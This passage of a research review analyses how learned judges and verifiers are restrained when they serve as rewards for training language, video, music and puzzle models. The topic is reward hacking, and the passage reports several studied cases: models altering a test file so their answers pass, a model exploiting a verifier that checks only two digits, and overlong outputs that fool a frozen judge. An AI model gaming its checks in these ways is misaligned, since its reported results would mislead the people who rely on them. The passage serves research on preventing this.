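| Each unrelated wrong proof | 0 | −0.58 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

The limited verifier ranks the valid proof first, but it encourages the faulty copy almost as strongly.

How serious this is depends on how one measures distance. The simplest measure counts edits, meaning changed characters or tokens. Any two different texts are at least one edit apart, so every verifier with scores between 0 and 1 is already 1-Lipschitz, and a limit of 1 or more has no effect. If the limit is below 1, no verifier can correctly score a valid proof 1 and a copy with one fatal edit 0. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) makes the related point that any reward function on texts up to a given length is automatically continuous, because there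 are finitely many such texts.

One can also measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes from text. This is more practical for a perturbation penalty, because one can add a little noise to a vector but not to a word. But if the embeddings mainly reflect a text's topic and wording, the two proofs are close together, and the limit again allows only a small margin between their scores. The scale of the embeddings is also arbitrary, and multiplying them all by ten makes the same limit ten times looser.

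If the distance between proofs were based on their meaning, a slope limit would do no harm and might help the verifier give similar scores to different wordings of the same proof. However, measuring this distance requires knowing which proofs are valid, which is the verifier's task.

The case for a smooth judge is stronger when small changes to an answer should have little effect on its score, as with many changes to the wording of a summary. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true reward is $L$-Lipschitz. Under this assumption, a reward model that gives two nearby answers very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. Let $P$ be the fraction of answer pairs within a distance $\delta$ whose scores are more than $m$ apart, with $m > L\delta$. They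 prove that these pairs add at least $2(\sigma(m)-\sigma(L\delta))^2P$ to the reward model's paired loss, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.1$, $m=2$ and $P=0.1$, the bound is about 0.025.

Ackermann and colleagues used this result to justify penalizing the learner's gradient, not the judge's. They acknowledge that distance between texts is hard to define, and that in reasoning tasks arguably only one exact answer deserves a reward, which would violate their assumption. In that case, a sharp change in the judge's score may be correct.

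### A verifier still has work to do at equilibrium

The convergence proof for R1 assumes that the discriminator ends up flat on and around the real data. This suits a GAN because the discriminator has nothing left to distinguish once the generator matches the data. But even if a prover writes only valid proofs, a sound verifier must still reject a copy of one with a wrong sign. A penalty that flattens the score around valid proofs makes this harder, especially near equilibrium, where R1 is supposed to help training converge.

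The rotation that R1 removes from the Dirac-GAN may not occur either. Consider a similar toy game in which the verifier scores correct solutions $\psi$ and incorrect ones 0. The prover has one weight $\theta$ and is correct with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The verifier learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the paired loss, $-\log\sigma(\psi)$. With infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

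$$\dot\psi=1-\sigma(\psi),\qquad \dot\theta=p(1-p)\,\psi$$

The first rate is always positive and does not depend on the prover. The second is positive whenever $\psi$ is, so the prover steadily improves and the dynamics do not rotate. The only problem is that $\psi$ grows forever. Adding $0.1\psi^2$ to the verifier's loss stops this growth at about 1.2. This suggests why a penalty on the size of the scores could be useful where a penalty on their slope is not.

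This toy game assumes a constant supply of incorrect solutions. Kirchner and colleagues ensured that supply by keeping solutions from earlier rounds. A verifier trained only on the current prover's solutions could lose the ability to detect errors that had become rare, which might produce cycles like those in a GAN.

A judge that learns to tell a model's solutions from an expert's resembles a discriminator more closely than a verifier that checks correctness does. The difference it detects disappears as the model learns to match the expert, so the argument that a discriminator should be flat at equilibrium applies to it more directly.

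### Smooth judges with blind spots

A slope limit restricts how quickly a verifier's score changes, but it doesn't ensure that the score is correct. If a verifier gives 0.9 to every solution in a family of wrong solutions, the limit doesn't penalize it for this, because the score doesn't change among them.

A prover can still learn well from a verifier that makes random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled a verifier that accepts correct solutions with one probability and incorrect solutions with another. Incorrect solutions die out if the first probability minus the second, $J$, is positive, and take over if it is negative. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones has $J=0.6$, so in this model it trains the prover more slowly than a perfect verifier but to the same final accuracy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)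 gives similar evidence from training on code. The best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the verifier made 5% errors of each kind and 0.869 when it made 30%, though each figure comes from a single run.

Systematic errors are different because a prover can learn to produce them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied incomplete tests for code and found little harm on average. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to code with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that were predictable.

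*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct solution and also some wrong ones. Training raises the total acceptance rate, whether the increase comes from correct solutions or wrong ones. Two effects determine whether the share of accepted errors grows. Training reinforces these errors in proportion to their current share, which always pushes the share up. Learning from correct solutions can also make the errors more or less likely.

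Moya and colleagues then proved that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the prompts, solutions, scores and gradients would be exactly the same if all the accepted solutions were correct. Regularization based only on the prover and verifier cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct solutions. The theorem does not cover a slope limit, which changes the verifier itself. But a slope limit also gives no information about which accepted solutions are wrong, so it is unlikely to offer that guarantee.

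Their language-model experiment shows how a flat verifier can fail. Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. The model had already learned from examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the verifier accepted. After training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The verifier's score did not depend on the digits it ignored, so a lower slope could not have helped, and the verifier needed to be more sensitive to those digits.

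Moya and colleagues instead checked whether some of the accepted answers were right and used these audits to correct the updates. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final accuracy to 95.2%.

### Small changes in score, large changes in behavior

Limiting the verifier's slope doesn't prevent abrupt changes in the prover's behavior. Xu showed that the best policy for a reward function can change abruptly even when the rewards barely change. Suppose two solutions both score 0.8 and the prover writes each half the time. Raising one score by 0.001 makes that solution the only best choice, so the best policy now writes it every time. If $m$ solutions tie and the prover writes each equally often, raising one score moves $(m-1)/m$ of the probability, which is 50% for two solutions and 90% for ten. Limiting the slope might even make near-ties more common, since a smoother verifier has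 to give similar solutions similar scores.

Xu obtained continuity by regularizing the learner. Entropy regularization adds a bonus of strength $\alpha$ for keeping the choice of outputs varied. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the fraction of probability that moves is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Treating a whole solution as one action gives $\gamma=0$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 0.5%, and in the example above the preferred solution's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%. This is a Lipschitz condition on how the best policy responds to the rewards, and it holds however steep the verifier is. The theorem compares the best policies for two reward functions, so it does not describe what happens during training. The bonus also costs some accuracy. With $\alpha=0.1$,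 a prover choosing between solutions that score 1 and 0.8 still writes the worse one 12% of the time.

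## 2025 to 2026: experiments with restrained judges as sources of reward

Recent studies have used discriminators to reward language models, music models and video generators. Most restrain the discriminator by controlling its training data, the timing of its updates or the range of its scores. Only DART, a method for small puzzle-solving networks, limits the slope of its critic with a technique from the GAN literature, and it passes the critic's gradient directly to the learner.

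### Imitating a teacher's text

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model that provides text but not the probabilities behind it. The usual method fine-tunes the small model (the student) on responses from the large model (the teacher). The paper's method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), instead treats the student as a generator and trains a discriminator to tell its responses from the teacher's.

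The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the last token's internal state into an unbounded score. For each prompt, it compares one teacher response with eight student responses, using the same paired loss as R3GAN. The student then learns from the scores through GRPO. Ye and colleagues do not describe any limit on the discriminator's slope.

Training used about 200,000 prompts from chatbot conversations. In a warm-up pass, the student was fine-tuned on the teacher's responses while the discriminator learned to tell the two models' responses apart. Two adversarial passes followed. GPT-4o then rated each student response and a reference answer it had written itself from 1 to 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined rating, so 50 means equal ratings. If the reference gets 8, a student needs about 8.3 to score 51.

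A 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. The table shows what happened when Ye and colleagues changed parts of the method for smaller students:

| Student | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.2 |
| | GAD | 50.8 |
| | GAD without warming up the student | 49.7 |
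| | GAD without warming up the discriminator | 49.0 |
| | GAD with a 14-billion-parameter discriminator | 50.5 |
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 |
| | GAD | 48.9 |
| | GAD with the ordinary GAN loss | 47.9 |
| | GAD with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator | 47.8 |

Ye and colleagues think that without the student's warm-up, the discriminator could tell the two models apart too easily. Without its own warm-up, the discriminator was too weak to give useful feedback. These results, and the lack of any benefit from a larger discriminator, suggest that the student and discriminator need to be well matched. But the differences are small, and the paper gives only one figure per setting.

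### Fixed and co-trained judges

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned a student, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With the co-trained discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

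This likely happened because the fixed discriminator had never trained on such long responses. A co-trained discriminator trains on them as soon as the student produces them, so it can learn to score them lower. Even with co-training, the 14-billion-parameter student's average response grew from 322 to 439 tokens, while the teacher's average was 329. Ye and colleagues also considered whether responses were an acceptable length when choosing which saved copy of each model to report.

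Fixed judges of video fail in a similar way. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a video diffusion model, against a frozen reward model that scores videos in the generator's compressed internal format. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but the share of videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%. By the end, the reward model gave generated videos an average score of 0.78 and real ones 0.54.

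Retraining the judge alongside the generator was not enough to prevent this. When Su and colleagues did so without further safeguards, the share of moving videos fell from 90% at step 300 to 19% at step 750. The generator was trained toward a fixed target score of 0.9, which it never reached, so the reward kept pushing it at every step. They replaced this target with the score of a real video for the same prompt, which removes the pressure once the generated video scores as high. After 100 steps from the same starting point, 69% of videos moved with the new target and 57% with the fixed one.

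The full method, CoRE, also keeps the internal features of generated videos close to those of real videos. It trains the reward model to score good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones. The comparison with poor real videos provides a training signal even when the reward model can no longer distinguish generated videos from real ones. Similarly, a verifier must still reject wrong proofs when the prover writes only valid ones.

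CoRE raised the total score on VBench from 83.96 to 84.92. The evidence for its long-term stability is weaker. Su and colleagues report results for the full method only up to step 600, before the point where the simpler version collapsed. Their tables also give different figures for what seem to be the same runs. For example, the share of moving videos after 500 steps with the fixed reward is 54% in one table and 67% in another.

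### Training on old mistakes

A co-trained discriminator may forget mistakes that the student has stopped making. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) changes GAD so that half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of earlier comparisons, each including the prompt, the teacher's response and a response from an earlier version of the student. The student still learns only from its current responses. Kirchner and colleagues had reused solutions from old provers for a similar reason.

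To see what the pool changes, consider the discriminator's best possible score. Ma and colleagues proved that for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ it is

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $q$ is the distribution of student responses in the discriminator's training data. The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it has no effect on comparisons between them.

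In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The best score for A is then 2.77 higher than for B. If recent students gave each answer half the time, mixing in their responses reduces the gap to 2.01. Ma and colleagues present this mixing as a way to make the reward less sensitive to the latest student. But with only two answers, GRPO's normalization cancels the change. Mixing affects the student only when it changes the order or relative spacing of at least three different scores.

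The pool can also preserve the discriminator's preference against a bad answer that the student has mostly stopped giving. Suppose the current student gives the answer 1% of the time, like the teacher, but recent students gave it 39% of the time. A discriminator trained only on the current student should score the bad answer the same as all the others. With the pool, the bad answer makes up 20% of the student responses in the discriminator's data, so an optimal discriminator scores it 3.2 below the rest. This helps keep the student from returning to the bad answer, but it also biases the reward by pushing the student to give that answer even less often than the teacher does.

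Ma and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They prove that the pool makes the rewards more accurate if it reduces their variance by more than the square of the bias it adds, but they assume that this condition holds rather than proving it. The bias should fade as old comparisons leave the pool, which holds only 4,096 comparisons from about the last 16 updates.

The experiments used students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, four sets of prompts, and three language models as evaluators. The pool improved on GAD in all 24 combinations, and the average gain for each pairing of student and evaluator was between 1.0 and 2.0 points. The discriminator trained on the same number of comparisons in both methods, so the gain does not come from extra training.

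The discriminator's accuracy on new responses was also steadier. Its standard deviation over 748 updates fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. These figures come from a single run, and each discriminator faced a different student, so the discriminator itself may not have been steadier.

A student's early mistakes can be useful for training even without a discriminator. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected one response per prompt from the student before any training. It then fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses and used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate judge, to teach it to prefer those responses to its original ones. SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40.

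The quality comparison is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from its paper, where students sampled their responses with some randomness, while SODA's students always chose the most probable token. The difference in training time is much harder to dismiss. When Chen and colleagues replaced the original responses with newer ones partway through training, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points. They suggest this happened because the newer responses were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's.

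### A discriminator combined with a verifier

A discriminator trained on a teacher's or expert's answers does not check whether an answer is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined one with an exact verifier. Their method, VARL, gives an answer $y$ the reward

$$r(y)=\mathbf 1[y\text{ passes the verifier}]\cdot D(\phi(y))$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, such as the final code without the reasoning before it. An answer that fails gets zero reward, however natural it looks, so the discriminator trains only on answers that pass.

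The reward's limited range matters because VARL uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so large scores would produce large updates. The discriminator's raw score, $\log(D/(1-D))$, is an alternative reward. If an answer is 1,000 times rarer in the demonstrations than in the model's output, the best discriminator gives it a probability of 0.001 but a raw score of −6.9.

Another problem with the raw score is that, with the best discriminator, it averages zero or less over the model's passing answers. A wrong answer earns zero, so the model could earn more by failing the verifier. Using the probability as the reward avoids this, since a passing answer always earns more than zero.

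Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

| Task | Model | Before VARL | After VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix bugs in Python programs | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% correct | 65% correct |
| Write stories that an AI evaluator prefers to human ones | Llama-3.1-8B | 2% preferred | 22% preferred |
| Solve arithmetic puzzles with a test file that the model can alter | Qwen2.5-3B | 20% correct | 60% correct |

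Training on the verifier alone gave similar accuracy to VARL on the first task, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. VARL's edits were about as small as those of human programmers. On the second task, the verifier was a language model that compared stories. Stories from a model trained on its verdicts alone won slightly more comparisons than VARL's, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

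The third task directly tests for reward hacking, because a model can pass by changing the test file instead of solving the puzzle. Training on the verifier alone led to hacking in more than 96% of answers, while training with VARL ended with hacking in about 1%. With VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacked answers became common, the discriminator learned to recognize them as the model's.

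Matching the demonstrations cannot fully explain the 1% hacking rate, because 10% of the demonstrations were hacked. If the model hacked every time, the best discriminator would give a hacked answer a probability of $0.1/(0.1+1)\approx0.09$ of being a demonstration. If the model hacked only 1% of the time, that probability would be $0.1/(0.1+0.01)\approx0.91$, which would reward more hacking. The model should therefore settle near 10%. The real discriminator was evidently not optimal for the current model, possibly because it also trained on old answers, including those from the early spike in hacking.

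These old answers come from two buffers, each of which supplies half of the model's answers in the discriminator's training data. One holds the most recent passing answers. The other holds a random sample of all passing answers so far, and therefore keeps much older answers than Ma and colleagues' pool does. The main experiments do not test VARL without the buffers, so the buffers' contribution is unknown.

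### Limiting what the judge can read

For stories, Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead of the full text. A discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, so the length of the model's stories swung widely during training and the model received lower reward.

This restriction resembles a smoothness constraint based on meaning. Two stories with the same description get the same score, however much their wording differs. But the restriction doesn't limit how much scores can differ when the descriptions differ, and someone has to decide in advance which features matter. A description of a proof's general approach could leave out a sign error that invalidates the proof.

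Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels to discourage the discriminator from judging by style. The positive examples are an expert's written reasoning and any of the model's solutions that reach the same answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors added. Both groups contain text by the model and text in the expert's style, so the discriminator can't succeed just by recognizing the author, which makes it more like a verifier than an ordinary discriminator is.

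Fanconi and colleagues also varied how many tokens the discriminator scores. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, a single score at the end of the solution led to 85.8% accuracy, a score every 15 tokens to 78.8%, and a score at every token to 38.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.1%. Across three models and three datasets, a single final score was the best of these options in seven of nine cases. Frequent scores help locate errors, but the team expected them to be harder to optimize reliably.

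### Slowing the judge's training

VARL updates its discriminator only when the discriminator's accuracy on the latest answers falls below 80%. Damani and colleagues wanted to keep the discriminator from becoming too strong for the model. The same concern led Arjovsky and colleagues to replace the original GAN discriminator.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule. Its model, GAPT, plays chords to accompany a live melody. Such a model tends to repeat a few safe chords when it is trained only on a reward for harmony. GAPT adds the reward $-\log(1-D)$, as in GAIL, from a discriminator $D$ that compares its chords with those in real songs.

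For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updates once for every five model updates. After that, it trains only when the average reward it gives over the last three model updates exceeds 1. If every chord sequence got the same score, that would require $D$ above 0.63, so the discriminator pauses until the model can fool it. Label smoothing also makes the discriminator less confident.

In simulations, GAPT's chords were more varied than those of the same model without the adversarial reward, and still fitted the melody. Twelve experienced musicians rated GAPT significantly higher than ReaLchords, an earlier model, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they had. ReaLchords used less training data and had no bonus for varied output, so the ratings do not isolate the discriminator's effect. Wu and colleagues also didn't test the update rule separately in their main experiments.

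A language model can still learn from a strong discriminator. In the run Ma and colleagues measured, no rule limited the discriminator and it identified the teacher's response about 90% of the time, yet the students improved. Even when the teacher's response outscores all of a student's responses, the student's scores can differ widely from one another, and a policy gradient needs only those differences.

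VARL may be more vulnerable because of how it calculates the reward. Suppose a confident discriminator gives two passing answers probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. VARL's rewards then differ by only 0.009, and its version of GRPO doesn't enlarge the gap. The raw scores behind those probabilities differ by 2.3, and GAD's normalization would enlarge even a small difference. Slowing the discriminator is therefore probably more useful with VARL's reward than with GAD's.

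### Judges whose gradient reaches the learner

Limiting a judge's slope has a clearer purpose when the learner follows the judge's gradient. In CoRE, the reward model's gradient passes through the last denoising step to the generator. Su and colleagues argue that this makes reward hacking especially fast, because small continuous changes to a video can raise its score, whereas text changes one token at a time. CoRE does not limit the reward model's slope, though Su and colleagues cite Kim and Sim (2026), who attribute reward hacking in diffusion models to sharp reward gradients.

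*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein critic whose slope is limited by weight clipping, a method from the GAN literature. The critic helps train small recurrent networks, not language models, to solve mazes, chess puzzles and Sudoku. Each network improves its answer over many passes and outputs a probability for each possible symbol in each position. The critic takes these probabilities as input, so its gradient passes directly back to the network. The network also learns from the correct solutions through ordinary supervised training.

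Gulrajani and colleagues had used the same method to train a text generator, but the critic could recognize real text because it was encoded as ones and zeros. DART makes the correct solutions less distinctive by adding noise to each one-hot vector and then applying a softmax. With ten symbols and no noise, the correct symbol gets a probability of only $e/(e+9)\approx0.23$, so the targets are much softer than with ordinary label smoothing.

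The next table compares DART with training on correct solutions alone and with training on softened solutions without a critic. The networks were trained on 9-by-9 mazes and tested on 31-by-31 mazes. The chess puzzles were also harder in testing than in training.

| Training | Large mazes solved | Chess puzzles solved at best | Chess puzzles solved after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 73.9% | 80.8% | 0.9% |
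| Softened solutions, no critic | 59.6% | 82.2% | 79.3% |
| DART | 99.9% | 84.8% | 11.1% |

Without the critic, the maze results varied greatly between runs. When trained only on correct solutions, one run solved nearly all the large mazes and another only 48%. Label smoothing without a critic reached 98.2%, so most of DART's gain on mazes did not require adversarial training. On chess, the critic improved the best result, but the network trained with it later lost most of that accuracy, while the network trained on softened solutions without a critic kept nearly all of its accuracy.

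The main experiments by Tran and colleagues do not compare weight clipping with an unrestricted critic or a gradient penalty, so these results do not show whether limiting the critic's slope helped. They also reveal little about verifiers for language models, which usually provide only a score for sampled text.

### What each method limits

The table lists the main restraints and the experiments that come closest to testing each one separately.

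| Method | Restraint on the judge | What it limits | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD with a pool | Half of each batch comes from earlier students | Training data | 1.0 to 2.0 points better than GAD |
| VARL | Trains only on passing answers, including old ones | Training data | None in the main experiments |
| VARL | Reads descriptions instead of stories | Input | Steadier training and higher reward |
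| Fanconi and colleagues' method | Scores only the end of a solution | Number of scores | Best in seven of nine cases |
| VARL | Gives rewards between 0 and 1 | Score range | None in the main experiments |
| CoRE | Stops rewarding videos that score as high as real ones | Useful score range | 69% of videos moved, against 57% |
| VARL and GAPT | Pauses when it is too far ahead | Training speed | None in the main experiments |
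| DART | Clips the critic's weights | Slope | None in the main experiments |

In most of the tests that isolate a restraint, the restraint applies to what the judge learns from or reads. These tests suggest that a judge can become more useful without becoming smoother, although none of the studies measured the judge's slope.

### Restraining the learner instead

Another way to reduce reward hacking is to leave the judge unchanged and restrict the model that learns from it. The usual method is a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its initial behavior. On the puzzles with an alterable test file, Damani and colleagues trained models on the verifier alone with penalty strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and all three models hacked more than 96% of the time. They explain that a hacked answer can reuse many of the same words and patterns as an honest one, so the penalty for it can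 be small. A stronger penalty might have prevented the hacking, but on the story task, stronger penalties limited how much the model improved. Wu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not prevent repetitive chords.

Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularization restricts the learner differently, by penalizing the gradient of its objective with respect to its own weights. This favors models whose reward would barely change if their weights changed slightly, whereas R1 favors a judge whose score barely changes when the sample changes slightly. The judge can therefore remain as steep as before, and it can also be a program with no gradient.

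A Lipschitz limit can also apply to the learner. Tran and colleagues cite Bear and others (2024), who constrain the recurrent network itself. The network applies the same function on every pass, so a function that stretches differences by 10% can enlarge a small error more than a hundredfold over 50 passes. The limit keeps these repeated calculations stable, regardless of the judge or loss used in training.
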